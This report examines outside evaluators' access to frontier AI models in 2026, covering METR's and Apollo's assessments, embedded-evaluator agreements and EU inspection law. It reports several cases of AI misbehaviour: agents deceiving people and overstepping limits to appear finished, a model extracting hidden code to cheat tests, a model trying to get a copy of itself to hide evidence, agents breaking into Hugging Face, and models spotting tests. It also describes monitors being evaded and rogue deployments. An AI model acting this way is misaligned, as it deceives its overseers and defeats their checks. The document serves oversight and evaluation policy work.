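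| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box | Outputs, unedited reasoning text, checkpoints, and versions without refusals or filters | Obvious dangerous abilities; whether the model cannot do something or merely refuses | Rare behaviour, hidden triggers, abilities that prompts do not bring out |
| 2. Grey-box | The probability of each output, retraining on the evaluator's own data, the safety filters' responses | Abilities that appear only after retraining; weak points in the filters | Problems that show only in the model's activations |
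| 3. White-box | Activations, custom methods of retraining, details of the training data, full reports of the company's own tests | Deliberate underperformance; behaviour that prompts never trigger; mistakes in the company's results | Unclear, since outsiders had not tried it on closed models |

Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it, but a product with millions of users could produce it every day. At the second level, the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to that answer without having to generate it.

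A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, an evaluator who can only send prompts has to guess the phrase. Charnock and colleagues argue that in this case even complete documents about the training data would not make up for the lack of access to the model's internals. But their evidence for the third level of access comes from open-weight models, and as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried that level on a closed model.

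The first two levels require at least 20 business days, and the third requires more. Nearly every test in the table of test lengths was too short for even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer the second level now, since companies have already provided many of its elements at some point. For example, OpenAI has let outsiders retrain a model on their own data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers details of their safeguards. Providing all the elements together for a month before a launch would be a much larger commitment.

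The labels can also be ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues put unedited reasoning text at the first level, while Hurel and colleagues, who adopt their scheme, put it at the second. Two companies could both say they gave "grey-box access" and mean different things, so a list of what the evaluator received is more informative than the name of the level.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's two deepest exercises of the first half of 2026 went beyond the usual tests in different ways. In one, during February and March, it studied AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether agents already working inside these companies could escape the companies' control. METR reported the results in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026.

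The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning text. They also answered questions about how they used and monitored their agents, and privately told METR about incidents in which agents misbehaved. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, summarises the findings under three headings.

- **Ability.** Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves.
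- **Motive.** Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and someone could disable or fool it.

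METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. But the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as the models improved.

A METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model that has to reason in readable text would expose its equivalent of those notes, so METR judged that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. That judgment depends on companies being able to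 read their models' reasoning.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the public report, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's summary. Drug companies have a similar right on Vivli to have confidential information removed. METR's arrangement lets an AI company withhold the evidence that would best support an adverse finding, and readers cannot tell how much was withheld.

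METR also relied on the companies' own reports of incidents, their descriptions of their monitoring, and their statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. The *Progress Report* mentions hands-on testing of monitors from inside a company only at Anthropic. METR therefore could not measure how often agents misbehaved unnoticed, and some of its conclusions rest on what it called "noteworthy absences of evidence". If a company reported no harmful events, there may have been none, or the company may have missed them.

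Still, the exercise covered companies' internal use of their models before they sell them, which a test before release leaves out. An agent could do damage during that period, long before a launch. An assessment repeated every few months can cover it, and METR ran a second one between August and October 2026.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning text. It also sent a guide to running the model as a coding agent and updated answers to some of the questions METR had asked for the Frontier Risk Report.

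METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The attempt failed because METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those cases. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

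| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these figures robust, but still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment, which addressed the main question, on the general trend in AI and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

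OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found the disclosure reassuring in one respect, because a company that detects and reports such behaviour would probably notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a future model with fewer known incidents, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

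That reasoning is sound but limited. A test of this kind offers little reassurance because it shows only that the monitors can catch clumsy misbehaviour. To learn whether they would catch a careful model, an evaluator has to study the monitors and the training process. METR wrote that this needs "deep access to internal systems", which traditional testing before release does not provide.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's article before publication. METR says both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. This candour makes the article more believable, but an informal understanding is least reliable when a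 finding would seriously hurt the company. OpenAI had little reason to block conclusions in this case, because METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not unusually dangerous.

In 2025, Anthropic showed METR both the full and the redacted versions of a report on the risks from its models, and METR commented publicly on the redactions (METR, 2025). This arrangement lets the company keep its secrets while allowing an outsider to warn readers if the redactions make the report misleading.

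### Why developers are cautious

Hurel and colleagues give the best public account of the security risks, in a matrix that rates the threats from each type of access as low, medium or high. They developed it with 39 experts, including staff from AI companies, and with support from Google, which has an interest in how strict access rules become. The ratings are expert judgments, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

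In the matrix, every type of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send prompts could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. The ability to alter a model's internals carries the most risk, because an attacker could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test ends increase all the other risks. Both problems are common and have standard remedies, such as security keys and logins that expire automatically.

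Few of the incidents Hurel and colleagues cite involve outsiders a company had invited to study its model. In the clearest case, Meta sent its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. This leak is a good reason not to send weights to evaluators, but a much weaker reason to refuse them access through an interface, where the weights stay on the developer's computers.

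The matrix seems to conflict with Charnock and colleagues, who say the second level is unlikely to pose significant security risks even though it includes retraining, which alters the model. The risk depends largely on how the company arranges the retraining. An evaluator who retrains a separate copy on the company's servers cannot tamper with the version that customers use, and some developers already sell limited retraining to the public. But the evaluator might still learn how to defeat the safeguards, which would be harmful if that knowledge leaked.

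Outside testing also takes staff time, because someone at the company has to set up access, monitor it and answer questions, often while colleagues are preparing a launch. Longer tests can also delay the launch. The best closed models lead the best open ones by only about four months, so waiting four weeks for a test of the finished model would use up roughly a quarter of that lead. Testing earlier checkpoints avoids the delay, but the model may change before release.

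Legal exposure probably matters to developers, although they say little about it in public. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it helped METR structure and negotiate the agreements for the Frontier Risk Report. A private report that describes a danger could later help a plaintiff show that the company knew about it. A ban on using the material in lawsuits, like the one in Yale's data use agreements, would bind the evaluator but might not stop a court from ordering the company to hand over the report.

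### Falling behind the insiders

*Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that outsiders will fall further behind the companies' own staff. Its main concern is access for using models to speed up research, as distinct from access for studying them. The essay lists five causes, starting with the one its author expects to be most severe:

- Companies may never release their best models.
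- They may release them months after their own staff start using them.
- Safeguards may block outsiders' work but not insiders'.
- Outsiders may be unable to afford enough use.
- Only insiders may be able to retrain a model for their own tasks.

A constant delay in access to new models can put outsiders at a growing disadvantage. If AI doubled the speed of research every six months, insiders would always work about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders with three-month-old models. The gap widens only if the doubling itself speeds up, as it does in the forecast the essay uses. In June 2028, under that forecast, AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast for insiders and about twice as fast for outsiders three months behind. By February 2029, it makes research 84 times as fast for insiders and 9 times as fast for outsiders. The author expects these numbers to overstate the gap, since outsiders often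 do work that AI speeds up less, and the argument depends on the forecast being accurate.

The essay also had some present-day evidence. In late June 2026, nobody could buy the most powerful models that companies were using internally. Anthropic had given its Mythos model to selected technology and infrastructure companies but apparently to few safety researchers. The author thought it about 10 percent likely that this generation would be the last that companies sold widely. Anthropic has since put newer models on general sale, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so that worst case has not happened.

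Safeguards already interfere with research on AI models. In comments on the essay, one researcher called the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's models "a huge issue" for work on controlling AI. Another said Apollo had no access to Claude Fable without its strict limits on AI research. A METR employee wrote that always working under those limits would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well a model can do such research.

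The commenters disagreed about whether evaluators should say publicly what access they have, or complain when they lack it. Those who favoured discretion argued that special access makes an organisation a target for hackers, and that announcing it prompts other groups to pester the company for the same. As long as access depends on goodwill, they wanted it to inconvenience companies as little as possible. The METR employee said METR normally describes its access when it publishes an evaluation, and would complain privately to the company before then. If poor access left METR unable to rule out an imminent catastrophe, it would also tell the government.

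Their critics replied that a company can easily ignore a few extra requests. They thought evaluators clearly should not bar themselves from saying that a model already on sale still had its safeguards on when they received it. One complained that safety groups were making the companies' arguments for them.

The critics have the better case, because an evaluator that stays silent about poor access spares the company the reputational damage of a visible refusal. The risk of hacking justifies hiding who holds the login details for an unreleased model. It doesn't justify hiding whether an evaluator tested a public model with its safeguards on, which readers need to know to interpret the result. But evaluators that complain may not be invited back, so many will probably keep quiet as long as companies can choose their evaluators freely.

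## Evaluators working inside AI companies, September to November 2026

In September 2026, when outside testers were still getting only days with new models, the heads of several AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. By the end of November, METR had published a study of Anthropic's research that drew on large amounts of internal data, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. But OpenAI's terms were narrower than its chief executive had promised, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

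### The attack on Hugging Face and the pledges

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, the company disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and called the incident a potential loss-of-control "warning shot".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show how the company uses its models internally or how good its monitoring is.

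Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that the model falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model remarked in 41 to 51 percent of samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. An evaluator inside the company could also look at the model's ordinary work for OpenAI's staff, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

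Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in support of the idea. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of the month, welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

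OpenAI's promise became vaguer within ten days. On 22 September the company said that outsiders would assess models during training as well as before launch, but it named no partners and set no terms of access. Evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work, as they had before. Constantin reports that OpenAI was talking to METR and Redwood Research, which had both investigated the Hugging Face attack.

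The same day, OpenAI published a document on what assessors should examine, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted them to check its safety cases, structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Assessors would ask whether the evidence held up, whether staff had kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. These are good questions for an outsider because a written safety case provides something definite to compare with the record, much as a trial protocol did for the researchers who reanalysed Study 329. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and the right to request redactions.

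### The evaluators' five conditions

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Staff of METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, also signed in a personal capacity, two months before OpenAI announced agreements with both organisations. The signatories wanted every leading AI company to admit evaluators on at least these conditions:

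1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. **Variety.** The company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company can request redactions only within a fixed time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
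4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits and can expect their funding to survive an unflattering finding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and can talk to staff candidly and one to one.

The letter recommends the forum's AEF-1 standard, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as an example of terms companies could adopt. METR had already used it for the Frontier Risk Report in May. Such a standard makes evaluations easier to compare because readers can see which conditions each company accepted or refused.

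### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In early October OpenAI fired three employees whose work brought them close to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the programme that wrote OpenAI's safety cases.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story to The Information, a technology news outlet, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak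 tried to follow them as they stood, while Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang, by their account, had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

These denials suggest that the case against the researchers concerned confidential information. An AI company has good reason to dismiss staff who share secrets without permission, and it needs clear rules about this, especially if outsiders are working in the building. The letter gives only the researchers' side, so it is not enough to establish whether they broke a rule. But if they are right that OpenAI was making up its rules as it went along, the remaining staff had little way of knowing what they could safely tell an evaluator.

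Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state how employees may work with outside safety groups, and not to use the firings as a pretext for backing away from embedded evaluators. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, cited the dismissals in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* as evidence that leaving oversight to the companies is dangerous.

### The four agreements

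OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November. They are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what happens inside models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's detailed review of the terms, reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises to the US government, and did not mention Altman's September pledge.

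The table combines the assessors' announcements with OpenAI's terms, as Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) report them. The redaction entries for METR and Goodfire, and METR's entries on employees and publication, give OpenAI's general rules for all assessors.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question studied | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Did models misbehave during one large training run in ways that OpenAI's checks missed? | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
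| Staff and duration | Six people for four months | A first phase on one training run, then probably a study of monitors | Staff approved by OpenAI, on site for six weeks from early December | Interpretability researchers in a continuing collaboration |
| Systems seen | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A few models with unedited reasoning, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Model internals |
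| Contact with employees | Pre-approved staff; others only after involving OpenAI | Discussions that the assessment needs | Through an OpenAI point of contact for disputes | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction right | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
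| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, covering released models only | Lessons as the work proceeds |

METR's assignment fills a gap in its Frontier Risk Report, which relied on companies to say how often their agents misbehaved. In the first phase, METR will examine only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and earns rewards for success. METR can search the transcripts and monitoring records for incidents that OpenAI's staff missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits and can change its searches as it learns more.

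Apollo will test four claims: that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' controls, that tough tests do not trigger such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. One clear incident would refute the claim about internal use, but confirming it is much harder because a model that hides its attempts well leaves few records for Apollo to find.

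Transluce will focus on OpenAI's tests more than its models. Good scores mean little if models can easily recognise the tests or if the tests miss the worst behaviour, and checking for these problems requires access to the tests and their transcripts. Apollo and Transluce will also have far more time than the few days that outsiders usually got before a launch.

### Attestation, and the right to describe limits

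Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitor for two weeks during training. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this and publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can search the monitoring records for a two-week gap and publish what it finds. Without access to those records, it can only report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

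The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, but it also means that a candid remark may reach the public only if the company agrees. The engineer may never make the remark. According to NPR, if employees who are not on OpenAI's approved list approach the assessors, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Few people would raise a serious worry that way a month after the company had fired three colleagues, at least one over dealings with outsiders.

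Apollo's right to report a refusal partly makes up for this. Readers of a published refusal learn that Apollo asked about something specific, which removes some of the uncertainty that protects silent managers in Dye's account. How much they learn will depend on how precisely Apollo can describe what it asked.

Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess and explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of disclosure "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal. The terms are better than those METR accepted for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. But OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind one of Apollo's conclusions, which readers would then have to take on trust.

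### How the terms compare with the five conditions

The assessors differ in how independent they are of OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce accepts no payment and keeps editorial control, while OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and a workspace. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Outsiders should give Goodfire's reassurance the least weight, even though its work may do the most to improve OpenAI's models.

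OpenAI does better on variety, with four organisations with different skills. However, all four concentrate on alignment and monitoring, while the signatories wanted evaluators across a range of risks. Each organisation also studies its own question, so readers will seldom see two teams reach different answers to the same question, as the two teams in Medtronic's deal with Yale did.

The terms only partly meet the transparency condition. Transluce will say publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it will describe its working conditions using AEF-1. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any "non-public information", a wider category than the critical interests in the open letter. Transluce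 also cannot publish results about internal-only models. Outsiders know least about these models, and the case for embedded evaluators rests largely on the risks such models pose before launch.

Transluce's published terms do not mention protection from lawsuits or guaranteed funding. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot punish it by withholding a fee, but could refuse to let it return. Both intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with "broader and deeper" access, but have not settled the details. An evaluator that wants that access has some reason to soften criticism in its first report.

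OpenAI does not meet the condition on access. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides which systems each assessor sees and must approve the Transluce staff who come on site. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable because they will handle unreleased models, but it could also use this power to keep out a well-informed critic.

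### Is this what Altman promised?

Sydney Von Arx, a critic of the programme who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four really seemed able to talk to employees. She considered interviews essential because employees "tell you what you're missing". She also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, in which staff discuss their work. Korbak wrote that Altman's pledge had been "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

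OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

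The critics are right about the promise, because "employee-like access" cannot reasonably describe access limited to a list of approved colleagues, without Slack. OpenAI's point about standards is weaker than it sounds, because AEF-1 already existed and the open letter had set out minimum conditions two months earlier. Neither settles every practical detail, and Anthropic has also said that embedded evaluation has no standards for access or reporting. But OpenAI did not need an industry standard to decide whether Transluce could publish findings about an internal model.

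A better argument for starting small is that Slack contains customers' information, personal matters and research secrets unrelated to safety, and a company that has never hosted evaluators has to work out how to keep those separate. A six-week trial is a sensible way to do that if the access then widens. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors for valuable work, but says that it has not kept Altman's promise and hopes the pilots will lead to something deeper. The terms OpenAI offers Transluce in early 2027 will be a good test of whether they do.

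### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, the day the open letter appeared. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including following models through training and speaking directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the deal as coming amid growing pressure on AI developers from regulators, companies and researchers.

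This is a much larger financial commitment than any OpenAI has announced, but Accenture is an awkward choice. It is already the largest business user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Constantin. The open letter would rule out an evaluator that does other significant business with the company. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem when it said in its announcement that money for such evaluation should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist. Until they do, Accenture has a reason to be lenient because, like a bond rating agency, it is paid by the company it judges, and it also depends on the product it is judging.

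### METR's study of research at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic has produced much more public evidence so far. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before companies or governments are prepared for them.

METR calls this a "high-access" assessment. Anthropic provided data on each stage of training, the computing power it used, the test scores of internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff, according to METR's summary, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR had been working for several months by then, so the project may well have begun before Amodei's pledge.

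METR estimated that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

The scores of unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. They also make it hard to argue that ability jumped once and the pace otherwise stayed the same, a view that, as Mowshowitz explains, the public models alone would allow.

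METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence from the public version. Anthropic said it had removed secrets that might help competing developers move faster. This is believable, since details of how a leading company trains its models would be very useful to its rivals. Helping rivals is also the kind of cost that Verrecchia thought most likely to keep firms silent.

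METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where evidence was withheld, but they cannot judge that evidence themselves. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

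METR published a companion review of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models, titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This is an adverse finding about the company's judgment of its own models.

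METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research (METR, 2026). METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic still gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access" later in the year. This is one encouraging case for evaluators who fear that a critical report will keep them from being invited back.

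### What the study did to Anthropic

The assessment got wide attention. AP (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to NPR, the findings worried people in the field, and some called for new regulation of AI systems that build more powerful successors. Anthropic had let METR in voluntarily, but doing so helped create demand for disclosure that the company could not control. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that legislators should see the unredacted report.

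The findings also drew attention to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study, had not seen the unredacted version, and was giving her own opinion.

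It is unclear how much all this hurt Anthropic. A drug company gains nothing when an outsider finds an unreported side effect. A report that Anthropic's models are doubling the speed of its research alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may please investors, who could see it as evidence of a lead over competitors. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the study, which led some researchers to revise their expectations. It would have faced a harder test if METR had found that its safeguards did not work.

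### Google, Meta and the reports still to come

Google has also let outsiders examine a new model since the September pledges, though through the older practice of pre-release testing. In October, Apollo reported on its test of Gemini 4 Argon, which misbehaved much less often than earlier Gemini models. The model also mentioned much more often that it was being tested, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. At one point it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo had the same difficulty in May with Meta's Muse Spark, which recognized tests at the highest rate Apollo had seen in any model up to then. Both tests examined models from outside the company, and the results illustrate why Apollo also wants to study training and internal use.

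Google and Meta had also opened their most capable internal models to METR for the first Frontier Risk Report in the spring, so both would have some experience to build on if they admitted embedded evaluators. The posts by Hassabis, Musk and Nadella commit their companies to little until someone turns them into contracts that name the evaluators and systems. OpenAI's experience suggests that much of what a company promises can be lost in that process.

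The first reports from evaluators embedded at OpenAI should arrive in 2027. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, and Apollo's four months will probably last until at least March. The reports' lists of refused requests, declined attestations and redactions may reveal as much about OpenAI's openness as the findings on its models do.

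## Laws and government agreements that require AI companies to admit outsiders

OpenAI could narrow its chief executive's promise of employee-like access because no law obliged the company to keep it. By December 2026, however, some laws and agreements required AI companies to give outsiders access. They differ most in whether they admit regulators, auditors or independent researchers. A regulator can demand access without the company's consent, but may publish little of what it learns. The company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. Independent researchers choose their own questions and want to publish what they find.

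| Measure | Who gains access | Start | Does it reach weights or internals? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The EU's AI Office and experts it appoints | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes, both | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators the developer engages | Published July 2025 | Internals, where appropriate | None of its own |
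| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer pays | 2028 for audits | Only if the audit needs them | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | Hiring due by 31 December 2026 | Not specified | None |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | 1 January 2027 | No | $1 million for a first violation |
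| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Not law | Not settled | Not settled |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers | August 2023 for public data, October 2025 for internal data | Covers platform data, not AI models as such | 6% of global turnover |

### Inspection by regulators

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Claude, has the strongest power to require access. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, if the information already gathered is not enough. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. Each request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

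Article 92 mentions programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means", which left developers room to argue about what they had to hand over. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) leaves much less room, because it states that the Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company may not add technical limits that materially hamper the evaluation. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

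The Commission may require a company to switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. Switching it off stops the company from learning which tests the inspectors run and preparing its next model for them. It also removes a record that could help trace a leak, and developers already cite leaks as a reason to restrict outsiders. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, had asked for better protection of models' security and stronger rights of defence in its April comments on the draft rules.

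The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models. It must consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The evaluators who know closed models best, such as METR and Apollo, know them through agreements with developers. The rules do not automatically bar such experts, but the Commission may have to accept less independence to get their experience.

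A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds a serious risk and initial evidence that the company broke the law.

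The public may learn much less than the inspectors. Experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the Commission may not disclose business secrets that it obtains for its proceedings. The EU's drug regulator publishes companies' study reports, but the AI rules don't create a similar archive of safety evidence.

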